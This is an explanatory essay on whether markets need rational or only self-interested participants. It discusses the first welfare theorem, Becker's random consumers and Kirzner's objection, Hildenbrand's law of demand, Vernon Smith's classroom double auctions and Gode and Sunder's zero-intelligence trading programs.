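# Do markets need rational people, or only self-interested ones?

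## Rationality, self-interest and the standard case for markets

Economists usually describe people in markets as rational and self-interested. Self-interested people pursue their own gain, whether or not they do it well. Rational people have consistent preferences, hold beliefs that follow the evidence, and choose the best available option. The best-known results on the efficiency of markets assume both traits. However, experimenters have found departures from rationality since the 1950s, and some economists infer that the case for leaving markets alone is weaker than the textbooks suggest.

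Others reject the inference. Steven Horwitz (2012), in *Do Free Markets Require Rational Actors?*, argued that competition reveals people's mistakes and rewards those who correct them, so a market can perform well even if the people in it reason badly. Whether he is right depends a good deal on the meanings of "rational" and "perform well", which people in this debate use loosely.

### What the two assumptions mean

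Self-interest concerns whose gain a person seeks, and rationality concerns how well they seek it. A person can have either without the other, as four hypothetical people show.

| | Pursues the aim well | Pursues the aim badly |
|---|---|---|
| **Own gain** | A dealer pays $3,000 for a van that she has good reason to think will resell for $4,000 | A gambler stakes his rent on red because black has come up five times running |
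| **Other people's gain** | A donor compares charities and gives to the one that saves the most lives per dollar | A donor who wants to help flood victims in the tropics posts them winter coats |

Critics of economics often treat "rational" as a polite word for "selfish". In their dictionary entry *Rationality*, Blume and Easley (2007) call this a mistake, because having preferences does not determine what those preferences are. Economists do tend to model people as caring only about themselves, but Blume and Easley regard this as a matter of style. They also note that preferences about other people need not be kind, since the device used to model altruism can also model racism. Kenneth Arrow, in an essay for the Stanford Humanities Center, defines rationality as "the efficient pursuit of some aims" and allows that those aims may include the welfare of others. He also mentions the irrational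 miser, who sacrifices everything else to money. But if the miser prefers money to his family's company, the standard theory gives an economist no grounds to call him irrational.

The theory is that permissive because it concerns how preferences fit together, and hardly at all what they are for. In *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, Daniel Hausman (2023) imagines a man who prefers a side serving of mouse droppings to one of carrots. That preference alone does not make him irrational, but combining it with a preference for good health does. Popular accounts of behavioural economics often use "rational" more narrowly, to describe a person who makes the most money. Lynne Kiesling, in *Horwitz*, points out that many choices fail that standard but suit the chooser's own ends perfectly well.

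Rationality in the wider sense has several parts, and a person can fail at one while managing the others. One part is consistency. Someone who prefers x to y and y to z should prefer x to z, a property economists call transitivity. The usual argument for it is the money pump. Suppose a woman prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x, and starts out owning z. She will pay a small fee to swap z for y, another to swap y for x, and a third to swap x for z. She then owns z again and has paid three fees.

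A rational person may still have false beliefs. In Hausman's example, Romeo finds Juliet apparently dead and takes poison. He would much rather elope with her, but he does not know that he still can. His belief is false, but it arguably follows from the evidence in front of him, so one can call him rational and badly informed. Many market models assume not only that people are rational but also that their beliefs are accurate. Economists call this second assumption "rational expectations", a label that Blume and Easley consider a misuse of the word "rational".

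Finally, a person with sensible preferences and sound beliefs may still not pick the best option. Richard Zeckhauser (1986), in *Comments*, reported that many of his fellow professors at Harvard had not spent one hour choosing among retirement plans, and had never considered some that offered them large tax advantages. Such errors may be random, or they may lean in a predictable direction, which economists call bias. A familiar example is loss aversion, the tendency to fear a loss more than one values an equal gain.

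### A market of six people

A numerical example illustrates the claim that markets are efficient. Three people each want one jar of honey. Ana would pay up to $10, Luis up to $7 and Carla up to $4. Three others can each produce one jar, which would cost Dov $2, Eli $5 and Fay $8. At a given price, demand is the number of jars buyers want and supply is the number sellers offer.

| Price | Jars wanted | Jars offered |
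|---|---|---|
| $3.00 | 3 | 1 |
| $4.50 | 2 | 1 |
| $6.00 | 2 | 2 |
| $7.50 | 1 | 2 |
| $9.00 | 1 | 3 |

At $6, the amount buyers want equals the amount sellers offer. A price that does this when everyone takes it as given is called a competitive equilibrium. Any price from $5 to $7 would also work here. Ana and Luis buy, Dov and Eli sell, and Carla and Fay don't trade.

The surplus from a trade is the buyer's value minus the seller's cost. The two trades here produce a total surplus of (10 + 7) − (2 + 5) = $10. This is the largest surplus possible, since a third jar would cost Fay $8 to make and be worth only $4 to Carla. Allocative efficiency is the surplus a market realises as a share of the largest surplus possible, so here it is 100%.

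Suppose instead that the six pair off by chance and bargain. Ana pays Fay $9, Luis pays Eli $6, and Carla pays Dov $3. Everyone gains $1, and there are three sales instead of two. But the total surplus is $6 of a possible $10, an allocative efficiency of 60%, because Fay has spent $8 on a jar while Carla holds one that she values at $4.

Economists also use a second standard, Pareto efficiency, which a state meets if nobody can become better off without someone else becoming worse off. The chance pairing fails this standard too. Fay could leave her jar unmade and Carla could pass hers to Ana. Ana's $9 would then cover the $4 of honey that Carla gives up and the $1 profit that Fay forgoes, leaving $4 for the three of them to share. Whenever money can change hands this freely, and a dollar counts the same whoever holds it, the same allocations meet both standards. Surplus also measures how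 far an allocation falls short, while Pareto efficiency only classifies it as efficient or not.

Neither standard has much to do with fairness. Buyers take $7 of the $10 surplus at a price of $5 and only $3 at a price of $7, yet both outcomes are fully efficient. Carla and Fay gained from the chance pairing but get nothing in equilibrium.

### From the invisible hand to a theorem

Adam Smith made his case for markets in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) without the concepts of surplus or Pareto efficiency. He wanted political economy to enable people to provide themselves with a plentiful "revenue or subsistence", so he was thinking about how much an economy produces. Smith wrote that we owe our dinner to the butcher's, brewer's and baker's regard for their own interest, not to their benevolence.

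Adam Smith's passage on the invisible hand concerns a man with capital to invest. He favours domestic over foreign industry because it is more secure for him, and he directs that industry towards the most valuable produce because he wants to profit. In doing so, Smith wrote, he comes "to promote an end which was no part of his intention". Smith claimed only that the investor "frequently" serves society better this way than when he means to serve it, though people often quote the passage as though it held without exception.

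Smith's argument is about motive, and it explains how a society can prosper without much benevolence. It also implicitly assumes some competence, since a selfish investor with poor judgment would put his capital in the wrong place and neither he nor the public would gain. But Smith did not picture people as calculating machines. Blume and Easley quote his story of a hunter who is good at making bows, trades them for meat, and "finds at last" that he eats better that way than by hunting. The hunter seems to learn this from experience.

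Calculation became central to economics in the 1870s, when William Stanley Jevons, Carl Menger and Léon Walras built the subject around people who maximise utility. Utility now means just a number that records where an option stands in someone's ranking. Economists now treat the first welfare theorem as the formal version of Smith's argument. The theorem is that every competitive equilibrium is Pareto efficient.

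The theorem concerns a whole economy, in which consumers start out with some goods and with shares in firms. Each good has a price, which everyone treats as fixed. In equilibrium, each consumer buys the bundle he likes best among those he can afford, each firm picks the most profitable production plan, and supply equals demand for every good. Dan Quint (2014), in *Some Beautiful Theorems with Beautiful Proofs*, proves the theorem by supposing it false. Some other feasible allocation would then leave everyone at least as well off and at least one person, whom Quint calls Bob, strictly better off. Here p denotes the equilibrium prices, x what a given person consumes in equilibrium, and x′ what that person would consume in the alternative.

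1. Bob likes x′ better than x, yet he bought x. Since he bought the best bundle he could afford, x′ must have been beyond his means: p·x′ > p·x.
2. Everyone else likes x′ at least as much as x, and for them x′ must cost at least as much as x. Suppose it cost less for someone. Quint assumes that some small change to a bundle would always please its owner, so this person could adjust x′ slightly, still pay no more than x costs, and have something better than x. A person who chooses the best affordable bundle would have bought that instead.
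3. Adding up over all consumers, the alternative costs more than the equilibrium allocation. Both start from the same stock of goods, so the extra value has to come from production. At prices p, then, some firm could have earned a higher profit than it did. But every firm was already maximising its profit, and that is a contradiction.

Each step depends on people choosing optimally. If Bob chooses badly, he may have been able to afford x′, and the first inequality no longer follows. Consistent, or transitive, preferences matter only at the second step, where a person who prefers the adjusted bundle to x′, and likes x′ at least as much as x, must also prefer the adjusted bundle to x. Without transitivity, the first step, applied to everybody, still rules out any alternative that every consumer would strictly prefer. Blume and Easley note that general equilibrium theory, the study of all markets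 at once, can do without both transitivity and the assumption that people can rank every pair of options. Self-interest appears only in the assumption that each person's utility depends on his own consumption.

The theorem applies to an economy that is already in equilibrium. Quint acknowledges that it gives no reason to expect an economy to get there, and a price that clears the market may not even exist. Suppose two people each have one apple and one pear. The first wants equal numbers of each fruit, while the second wants as many as possible of either one. At any positive prices, the first person keeps what they have, but the second wants to trade one fruit for more of the other. If either fruit is free, the second wants an unlimited amount of it. No price clears this market, even though both people are perfectly rational.

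### What missing markets ask of people

Beliefs have played almost no part so far, because everyone in the theorem can see every price. In the full version of the theory, these include prices for future delivery under specific conditions. An umbrella for delivery next June if it rains is a different good from one for delivery next June if it stays dry, and both have a price today. Most such markets do not exist. Arrow (1986), in *Rationality of Self and Others in an Economic System*, asked what their absence means for the people who have to decide without them.

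With a full set of markets, a grower deciding whether to plant apple trees only has to compare her costs with today's prices for apples delivered in ten years, in wet years and in dry ones. Without those markets she has to forecast the price, which will depend on how many other growers plant now. Their planting depends on their own forecasts, which include guesses about growers like her. Arrow called this "an informational burden of an entirely different magnitude" from choosing well at known prices. It also undercuts a favourite argument for markets, that people need to know little besides prices.

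Arrow concluded, as Zeckhauser quotes him, that the strain on people's powers of calculation is "incompatible with the limits of the human being". He also worried that when markets are missing there may be a continuum of equilibria, so even perfect rationality would not determine what happens. His other worry was that rational people should not trade merely because they hold different information, though people on stock exchanges do so all day. If someone offers to sell a share because she has heard bad news about the company, her offer is itself a reason to refuse it.

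Zeckhauser did not dispute the strain, but he thought the useful question was whether people, given their limits and the decisions they actually face, come reasonably close to the best result. He knew of no hard evidence on this, though anecdotes suggested to him that people choose everyday purchases better than occupations or pensions. It also puzzled him that prices in real markets mostly move sensibly when economists' models permit so many stranger outcomes.

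If hardly anyone can do what the full theory requires, then whatever order we see in markets must come largely from something else. Axel Leijonhufvud (1993), in *Towards a Not Too Rational Macroeconomics*, proposed asking first how "believably simple people" cope with very complex situations, and then when their dealings in markets add up to an efficient pattern and when they don't.

### Three claims about markets

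People who say that markets "work" may mean that markets respond to prices in an orderly way, so that when the price of honey rises, people buy less of it and producers offer more. They may also mean that markets realise the gains from trade, which is what allocative efficiency measures, or that markets serve people's welfare. When Horwitz writes that "the system as a whole produces rational outcomes", he could mean any of these three things, and evidence for one is easy to mistake for evidence for another.

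The honey traders show how much the claims differ. A tax of $3 per jar cuts sales from two jars to one in competitive equilibrium, and from three to none in the chance pairing, where each pair had only $2 of surplus. Sales move in the right direction both times, but no one could tell from that alone that the chance pairing was wasting 40% of the possible gains before the tax.

Now suppose the jars hold a tonic that the buyers believe will cure a cold but that does nothing. Ana, Luis and Carla are willing to pay as much as before. The market clears at $6, and an economist who measures value by willingness to pay will report a surplus of $10 and an efficiency of 100%. But Ana and Luis have paid $12 for a useless tonic. Dov and Eli spent $7 making it and kept the other $5, so the group is $7 worse off than if nobody had traded.

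Each claim therefore needs its own test. To check for an orderly response, an investigator need only change prices and watch quantities. To check whether a market realises the gains from trade, the investigator must know the buyers' values and the sellers' costs. This is easy in a laboratory, where the experimenter assigns them, and hard almost everywhere else. Welfare is the most difficult to test, because the investigator needs evidence beyond people's purchases of what is good for them. Blume and Easley warn that where people err systematically, a welfare economics built on observed choices is "at best misleading".

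Knowing that a market fails the welfare test does not settle what a government should do about it. Zeckhauser imagines an economy with two equally important sectors, food and housing. People buy food very rationally but fall into one psychological trap after another when they deal in housing. The law requires heavy government involvement in exactly one sector, and Zeckhauser knew of no theory or study that showed which one to choose.

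## Budget limits: why random shoppers still buy less when prices rise

People who choose badly still cannot spend more than they have. In *Irrational Behavior and Economic Theory* (1962), the economist Gary Becker asked how much of the theory of demand follows from that fact alone. He focused mainly on the law of demand, the rule that people buy less of a good when its price rises. Becker derived this rule for consumers who pick at random, instead of assuming, as textbooks do, that they pick the best bundle of goods they can afford.

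### The random shopper

Suppose a shopper has $100 to spend on coffee and bread, which both cost $1 a unit. Her budget line contains every combination that costs exactly $100, from 100 units of coffee and no bread to 100 units of bread and no coffee. If she picks a point on this line at random, with every point equally likely, she buys 50 units of coffee on average. If the price of coffee rises to $2, she can afford at most 50 units and buys 25 on average. In general, a shopper who chooses this way with income m buys an average of m/(2p) units of a good priced p, which is half the m/p units she can afford.

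Part of the fall from 50 to 25 happens because the shopper's $100 now buys less. To separate this from the effect of the price itself, economists imagine giving her enough income to afford her old average bundle. That bundle, 50 units of each good, now costs $150. With $150 she can afford up to 75 units of coffee, and she buys 37.5 on average, which is still less than 50.

| Price of coffee | Income | Most coffee she can afford | Average purchase |
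|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $100 | 100 | 50 |
| $2 | $100 | 50 | 25 |
| $2 | $150 | 75 | 37.5 |

A rational shopper who used to buy 50 units of each would respond in the same direction. On the new budget line, every bundle with more than 50 units of coffee would have cost her less than $100 at the old prices. She could have bought any of those bundles before and chose not to, so she has no reason to choose one now.

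In the uncompensated case, a single random shopper has a one in four chance of breaking the law of demand by buying more coffee at $2 than she did at $1. But Ricottone's *Irrational Behavior and Economic Theory* quotes Becker as saying that what is merely probable for one household "becomes a certainty for a large number of independent ones". With 100 shoppers choosing independently, average purchases fall by 25 units, give or take about 3.

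Average purchases fall as the price rises even if choices are not spread evenly along the budget line. In *A Quick Look at Becker's Irrational Consumer*, Peck (2006) lets the share of income spent on coffee follow any probability distribution. If the average share is a, average purchases are am/p, which falls as p rises. A rational consumer who always spends the fraction a of her income on coffee would buy the same amount. If shoppers instead pick at random from all the bundles they can afford, including those that leave money unspent, average purchases are m/(3p), which also falls as p rises.

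However, Peck's proof requires the distribution of income shares to stay the same when the price changes. Suppose coffee rises from $1 to $1.20 and shoppers take the higher price as a sign of quality, raising the average share of income they spend on it from 50% to 70%. They then buy 58 units on average, up from 50. The budget limit rules out some bundles, but people can still choose more of the expensive good from the bundles that remain. Becker's argument therefore covers errors unrelated to the price, but not every bias.

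### Creatures of habit

Becker's other irrational consumer keeps buying the same bundle until the budget makes that impossible. When coffee doubles in price and incomes stay at $100, a man who used to buy 80 units can afford at most 50. A woman who used to buy 30 can still do so, but she has to cut her bread from 70 units to 40. Suppose people's coffee purchases were spread evenly from 0 to 100 units, and everyone now buys as much of their usual amount as they can afford. Those who bought up to 50 units still average 25, and everyone else drops to 50, so the overall average falls from 50 to 37.5.

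Compensating shoppers for the price rise weakens the effect. Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer (2013) explain in *The economic consequences of homo economicus* that with $150 each, people who drank less than 50 units can keep their old bundles, and only the heavier drinkers have to change. If the heavier drinkers give up bread before coffee, only those who bought more than 75 units have to cut back on coffee, and the average falls only to about 47. The woman who buys 30 units of coffee and 70 of bread spends $130 and leaves $20 unspent. Langlois (1985) points out in *Rationality, institutions, and explanation* that in a world of two goods, this is a waste for anyone who prefers more to less.

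The argument from habit also works better for price rises than for price cuts. When coffee gets cheaper and incomes stay the same, everyone can still afford what they bought before, so nobody has to buy more.

Becker's method applies to fewer cases than the textbook theory because it works only when a change removes some of a person's options. Marcus Shera, writing for Econlib, gives the example of a mugger who stops a pedestrian. The pedestrian can hand over his money or keep walking and risk being shot. A rational pedestrian hands over the money. The threat makes walking on dangerous but not impossible, so a pedestrian who chooses at random will walk on as often as he would have without a mugger. The same is true of any penalty that comes after the choice, such as a speeding fine.

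### Who changes the price?

Becker wrote that "households may be irrational and yet markets quite rational", but Sundstrom (2014) warns in *Gary Becker, RIP* against reading too much into the remark. Like the honey traders who paired off by chance, random shoppers can respond to prices in the right direction and still waste gains from trade. A coffee lover and a bread lover who shop at random will take home the same bundle on average, though both could gain by swapping. Of the three claims about markets, Becker supported the one about orderly responses and left the other two open.

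Israel Kirzner, an economist of the Austrian school, thought that Becker had not even explained the orderly response. In a reply published later in 1962, he accepted that random shoppers buy less at higher prices, but asked where the higher prices come from. Suppose 100 of the random shoppers above together buy about 5,000 units of coffee at $1, and then the harvest fails and only 2,500 units reach the shops. The shoppers would buy just that amount at $2, but somebody has to notice the shortage and raise the price. If the shopkeepers are irrational too, they may leave the price alone or even cut it. Kirzner concluded, in a passage that Langlois quotes, that "it cannot be assumed that all market participants are price-takers". Becker could treat shoppers as irrational only because he relied on sellers to set prices rationally.

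Becker answered in 1963 that when the price is too high, some firms cannot sell all they want to. He thought this narrowed the range of prices and quantities open to them and so lowered the average price they charge, whether or not they are rational. Kirzner replied that firms can set any price they like in the short run, and that irrational firms do not particularly tend to lower their prices when goods pile up. Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer say that Becker ignored the problem of how prices form. Langlois's account shows that Becker did try to solve it, but Langlois thinks he failed. Langlois seems to be right, because a firm with unsold stock can still keep its price high. Firms that overcharge may eventually go bankrupt, but that process is slower and has its own complications.

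The arithmetic of the random shopper still holds, but the objection shows that budget limits explain how purchases respond to a price, not the price itself. The objection also requires less rationality than one might expect. A shopkeeper who raises her coffee price by ten cents whenever she sells out, and lowers it by ten cents whenever she has some left over, will get from $1 to $2 in ten steps without knowing anything about the harvest or her customers' tastes. Langlois stresses that Kirzner was defending the idea that people act purposefully, not that they find the best available option.

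Kirzner also objected more generally to ignoring people's purposes. If molecules had purposes, he wrote, "no physicist would dare ignore the information". Liberty Matters' *Austrian versus Chicago Formalism* (2018) applies the point to new products. Becker's shoppers choose among existing goods, so such a model cannot explain why someone saw an unmet want and created a new market to serve it.

Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer suspect that Becker tacitly relied on an auctioneer, an imaginary official who calls out prices until supply matches demand. They would replace the auctioneer with the rules of a real market. They cite simulations of "zero-intelligence" traders, programs that post random bids and asks and so produce prices as well as respond to them.

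### "As if" rational and "as if" random

Economists often concede that nobody consciously maximises utility but argue that people choose as if they did. Moscati and Tubaro (2009), in *Random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory*, examined how Becker's random shopper affects this defence. At first sight, the example supports it. Critics had complained that real households are impulsive or set in their ways, and Becker could answer that the law of demand would hold anyway.

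But the law of demand was also the main evidence that households behave as if they were rational. *Gary Becker's irrational agents still find an equilibrium* (Murray, 2024) quotes Becker as saying that households also behave "as if" they were irrational, and that the evidence for the first statement "can equally well justify the second". Because both hypotheses predict the law of demand, it gives no reason to prefer either.

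Some readers use this result against the theory Becker was defending. Shalizi (2018), in *Of Microfoundations (In Memoriam Gary Becker)*, objects that being superfluous is a strange reason to keep an assumption, and asks why economists should not also assume that utility is purple. Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer reach a similar conclusion from Milton Friedman's view that economists should judge assumptions by their predictions. Random choice is a weaker assumption that also predicts the law of demand, so by Friedman's test economists should prefer it. They would then have to give up the claim that markets are efficient, because that claim depends on people choosing well.

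Rationality still adds something to the theory of demand. Rational and random shoppers both buy less of a good, on average, when its price rises, but they differ in how consistently each person chooses. Experimenters can test for consistency by giving someone several budgets and comparing the choices. Hammond (2012) considers the laboratory well suited to such tests because prices and incomes are easy to change there and tastes have little time to shift.

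Suppose a subject faces the two budgets from before, $100 with coffee at $1 and $150 with coffee at $2. She picks 30 units of coffee and 70 of bread from the first, and 60 of coffee and 30 of bread from the second. The second bundle would have cost $90 under the first budget, so her first choice implies that she prefers the first bundle. But the first bundle would have cost $130 under the second budget, so her second choice implies the opposite. No consistent ranking of bundles can explain both choices.

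Someone who chooses at random will contradict herself in this way only one time in six. To do so, she must buy less than 50 units of coffee under the first budget, which has a probability of 1/2, and more than 50 under the second, which has a probability of 1/3. If 83% of subjects pass this test, they are doing no better than random choosers would. An experimenter who used twenty separate pairs of budgets like these would learn much more, since a random chooser has less than a 3% chance of passing all twenty.

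In *Becker random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory* (2011), Moscati and Tubaro surveyed six experiments that used Becker's random consumer as the rival hypothesis. They judged the "as if" defence weak in several senses and thought it had harmed the design of experiments on rational choice.

### When rational people produce unruly demand

Becker showed that rationality is not necessary for orderly demand, and it is not sufficient either. The random shoppers had a fixed amount of money, but many people earn their income by selling something, so a change in its price makes them richer or poorer.

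Suppose a group of growers owns 100 bags of coffee, and a group of townspeople owns 200 loaves of bread. The growers want one loaf with every bag of coffee, and the townspeople want four loaves with every bag. Everyone buys as much as they can afford in exactly the proportions they like. The table gives the price of a bag in loaves, and its last column shows what the same people would buy on average if they picked points at random on their budget lines, as Becker's shoppers do.

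| Price of a bag | Growers want | Townspeople want | Total, if rational | Total, if random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 loaf | 50.0 | 40.0 | 90.0 | 150.0 |
| 2 loaves | 66.7 | 33.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 3 loaves | 75.0 | 28.6 | 103.6 | 83.3 |

When the price of coffee rises, rational townspeople buy less, but the growers become richer and keep so much more of their own crop that total demand rises. The market clears at two loaves a bag, where people want all 100 bags that exist, but it won't stay there if anything disturbs it. If the price falls below two loaves, some coffee goes unsold, and a sensible seller cuts the price further, which leaves even more unsold. The shopkeeper's rule that answered Kirzner's objection would therefore drive this market away from equilibrium, though it would bring the market back if buyers chose at random.

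Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu showed in the early 1970s that such cases are not isolated. They studied excess demand, the amount of each good that people want minus the amount they own. If everyone is rational and has ordinary preferences, total excess demand has three properties. It changes without jumps as prices change. It stays the same if all prices double, because people can then afford what they could before. And its total value across all goods is zero, because people spend what they earn. They proved that almost nothing else follows. Some economy of rational consumers, with at least as many consumers as goods, will produce any pattern of excess demand that has these three properties, over any range of prices that stays clear of zero. Such an economy may have many equilibria, and prices may move away from all of them.

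The theorem shows that total demand could follow a strange pattern if a theorist chose everyone's tastes and possessions to produce it. Real populations may look nothing like this invented one. So if total demand is usually well behaved, the explanation may lie in facts about the population that the assumption of rationality leaves out.

### Order from differences between households

Werner Hildenbrand looked for those facts in the differences between households. In *On the "Law of Demand"* (1983), he began with the two effects of a price rise, which gives people a reason to switch to other goods and also makes them poorer. The first effect reduces purchases if people choose consistently, and the compensated shoppers showed that it also does so on average if they choose at random. The second effect can increase purchases, because people buy more of some goods, such as cheap staples, when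 they get poorer.

A household that buys x units of a good loses x dollars of purchasing power when the price rises by $1. If it would buy b more units for each extra dollar of income, this loss cuts its purchases by x × b. For a cheap staple, b is negative. The effect on total demand depends only on the average of x × b across households, so households that buy a lot count for more. By the chain rule, x × b is half the rate at which x² grows with income, so the loss reduces total demand as long as the average of x² rises with income.

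Now suppose that all households with the same income buy the same things, and that incomes are spread evenly from zero to some maximum M. Averaging x × b over these incomes adds up every rise and fall in x² between the poorest household and the richest. The poorest has no money and buys nothing, so the average is X²/(2M), where X is the amount the richest household buys. This cannot be negative. The result holds even if households buy less of a staple as their incomes rise over a wide range, and even though some households would buy more of it when its price went up.

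Peck notes that Hildenbrand's model is formally close to Becker's. Becker averaged over the random choices of one shopper, or of many identical ones, while Hildenbrand averaged over many households that differ. Hildenbrand's framework is more general because it allows any number of goods.

The argument works for any distribution in which higher incomes are never more common than lower ones. In real distributions, however, few households have almost no income and many are somewhere in the middle. Hildenbrand therefore dropped the assumption in *Market Demand* (1994) and found, in British and French household surveys, that households' purchases become more spread out as income rises. The surveys do not show what a given household would buy with a little more money, so he inferred it from slightly richer households. Like Becker, he took incomes as given, so his argument does not cover the coffee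 growers, whose incomes rise with the price of coffee.

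## Trading rules: markets of programs that bid at random

Becker's random shoppers respond sensibly to prices, but as Kirzner objected, somebody still has to set those prices. On many exchanges, buyers and sellers set them by making offers to one another under fixed rules. To find out how much such rules contribute, economists have studied small laboratory markets, first with people and later with computer programs that bid at random.

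### The double auction

In a double auction, buyers post bids, sellers post asks, and a trade occurs when a bid meets or exceeds an ask. Many stock exchanges use some version of it. *Agent-Based Models and Human Subject Experiments* (Duffy, 2006) describes the rules that experimenters usually follow. Anyone may post a quote at any time, but a new bid must be higher than the current best bid, and a new ask must be lower than the current best ask. Everyone can see the best bid, the best ask and the prices of past trades. If a new bid reaches the best ask, the two traders exchange one unit at the ask price. If a new ask reaches the best bid, they trade at the bid price. In many experiments, a trade also cancels all other quotes.

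The honey traders could use these rules without knowing each other's values or costs. Suppose Luis bids $3 and Fay asks $9.50. Ana raises the bid to $5, Dov cuts the ask to $6, and Ana accepts. Ana and Dov leave the market, and of the four traders who remain, Luis and Eli are the only pair who can both gain from a trade. The price must be between $5 and $7, which is also the range of equilibrium prices. If they trade, the market has realised the full surplus of $10.

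The rules do not guarantee this result. If Fay opens with an ask of $9 and Ana accepts before anyone undercuts it, Carla may then buy from Dov, and Luis from Eli. These are the same trades as in the chance pairing, which realised only 60% of the surplus. Experiments can test whether a double auction usually does better.

### Vernon Smith's classroom markets

Edward Chamberlin ran an early market experiment, published in 1948, in which buyers and sellers walked around and haggled in pairs. Gjerstad and Shachat recount in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency* that prices varied widely and the traders captured only part of the surplus. In *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior* (1962), Vernon Smith made two main changes. His traders called out bids and offers to the whole room, and they repeated the market several times so they could learn from experience.

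Most of the traders were university students. Each buyer received a private card showing the most he could pay for one unit of an imaginary good. Each seller's card showed the least she could accept. Smith told them to think of the difference between the price and the number on their card as profit, and never to trade at a loss. A buyer and a seller who agreed on a price dropped out until the end of the period, which lasted five to ten minutes. Everyone then started again with the same card.

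In the first market, 11 buyers had values from $0.75 to $3.25, and 11 sellers had costs over the same range. Supply and demand predicted six trades at $2.00. But Smith's instructions also allowed each buyer to trade with the seller whose card showed the same number, which would have produced 11 trades and no surplus. The last column of the table gives the standard deviation of prices around $2.00, as a percentage of $2.00.

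| Period | Average price | Trades | Deviation from prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $1.80 | 5 | 11.8% |
| Second | $1.86 | 5 | 8.1% |
| Third | $2.02 | 5 | 5.2% |
| Fourth | $2.03 | 7 | 5.5% |
| Fifth | $2.03 | 6 | 3.5% |

Theory also predicted that five of the buyers and five of the sellers would never trade. Over the five periods, only one of those buyers and one of those sellers traded, both in the fourth. Prices moved towards the predicted level in most of Smith's other markets too. He thought this happened because traders learned from the quotes and prices they heard, and said he could not imagine any real market approaching equilibrium without some such learning.

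In one of the exceptions, every seller had a cost of $3.10, which was also the predicted price, so a seller who traded at that price would make no profit. The sellers held out, and the price stayed about 20 cents above that. Smith then ran the same market with real money and paid everyone an extra five cents per trade. By the third period, every trade took place at $3.10.

In another market, only sellers could make offers. Buyers overpaid at first, realized this when later prices fell, and then refused high offers. The price settled about 13 cents below the predicted $2.25. When Smith let buyers make bids too, prices immediately moved back towards $2.25. The people and their cards were the same throughout, so the trading rule probably caused the change, though Smith wanted more experiments before drawing a firm conclusion.

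### Traders with zero intelligence

Shyam Sunder, an accounting scholar, became interested in computer traders after the stock market crash of 1987, which many people blamed on automated trading. He taught a course at Carnegie Mellon University in which students wrote programs that traded in a double auction. In *The importance of structural rationality*, Sunder recalls that the students wanted a program of his to compete against. He and Dhananjay Gode wrote one whose strategy was a single line of code that picked a price at random. A market of 12 copies realised about 99% of the surplus, and the two men spent months looking for a bug.

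In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, Gode and Sunder (1993) reported experiments with two versions of a trading program that chose prices at random. The unconstrained version bid or asked any price up to 200, with every price equally likely. The other version followed a no-loss rule, so a buyer picked a price between zero and its value, and a seller picked one between its cost and 200. Neither version had any memory, responded to other traders' quotes or was designed to seek a profit.

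Each market had six buyers and six sellers, who could each trade several units but had to trade their most profitable unit first. Gode and Sunder tried five different sets of values and costs. For comparison, graduate business students traded in the same markets. The students had four minutes per period, while the programs had 30 seconds. Duffy gives the average efficiencies.

| Traders | Allocative efficiency |
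|---|---|
| Random programs without the no-loss rule | 78.3% |
| Random programs with the no-loss rule | 98.7% |
| People | 97.6% |

Gode and Sunder concluded that the efficiency of a double auction comes largely from its structure, whatever the traders' motivation or intelligence. They wrote that Adam Smith's invisible hand "may be more powerful than some may have thought".

The figure of 78.3% depends heavily on the values and costs that Gode and Sunder chose, so it does not by itself show that a market does fairly well even if traders have no sense at all. Suppose the honey traders bid without the no-loss rule until all six have traded. However they pair off, the surplus is $6, as in the chance pairing. If Fay's cost were $18 instead of $8, the maximum would still be $10, because she should not trade in either case. But the surplus would be −$4, and the efficiency −40%. With the no-loss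 rule, Fay would never sell.

### How random bids realise the surplus

Gode and Sunder (1997), in *What Makes Markets Allocationally Efficient?*, explained the result by examining what individual trading rules contribute. A market can lose surplus in three ways:

- Traders make trades at a loss.
- Traders miss trades from which both sides would gain.
- Traders who would be priced out in equilibrium take the place of others who have more to gain.

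The no-loss rule prevents trades at a loss, and giving traders more chances to bid makes missed trades rarer. In the simplest possible market, one buyer values a jar at $1 and one seller has a cost of zero. In each round, both pick a price between zero and $1 at random. The bid is as likely to be above the ask as below it, so they trade in half of all rounds. If the market closes after one round, its expected efficiency is therefore 50%. If they can try up to five times, the probability that all five attempts fail is 1/32, so they trade with a probability of 31/32, or about 97%, even though their bids don't improve from round to round.

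The remaining danger is that the wrong people trade. Suppose the seller gives the jar to the highest bidder. One buyer values it at $1, and many others value it at 50 cents each. Each buyer bids at random between zero and their own value. One of the others will almost certainly bid close to 50 cents, so the $1 buyer loses the jar half the time, when she bids less than that. The market then loses 50 cents of surplus, so the expected loss is 25 cents.

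If the crowd values the jar at 90 cents, the $1 buyer is outbid nine times in ten, but only 10 cents of surplus is lost each time. If the crowd values it at 10 cents, she is outbid only one time in ten, but 90 cents is lost when she is. The expected loss is 9 cents in both cases. In general it is v(1 − v), where v is the crowd's value, which is never more than a quarter of the maximum surplus. When people who value the jar much less than she does get it, a lot of surplus is lost, but they are unlikely to outbid her. If the seller instead gave the jar to someone at random, the crowd would nearly always get it, and almost all the surplus could be lost.

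A double auction offers more protection, because a member of the crowd gets the jar only if the seller also asks a low enough price. Sunder reports that in the simple model he and Gode used, the expected efficiency of a double auction with many rounds can fall to about 80% but no lower. So the 99% in the original experiments doesn't hold for double auctions in general, though it wasn't just luck.

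### Second chances

All this depends on random traders having repeated chances to bid. LiCalzi, Milone and Pellizzari (2008), in *Allocative efficiency and traders' protection under zero intelligence behavior*, found that Gode and Sunder's market provided those chances through a little-noticed rule. Whenever two programs traded, the market cancelled all other quotes, and the programs that had posted them could pick new prices.

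LiCalzi and his colleagues simulated markets of 200 random traders who obeyed the no-loss rule. They compared markets that cancelled quotes with markets where quotes stayed in place and each trader quoted a price only once. Average efficiency was 91.0% with cancellation and 49.7% without it. Missed trades accounted for almost all of the difference. Without cancellation, a buyer who happened to bid very low could not raise the bid later, even if many sellers would have accepted a slightly better offer.

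A drawback of cancelling quotes is that traders who would be priced out in equilibrium can trade more easily, because they no longer have to compete with good offers that others made earlier. Their trades wasted 3.5% of the surplus with cancellation and only 0.8% without it. LiCalzi and colleagues found that a market could do about as well by cancelling quotes after only some of the trades.

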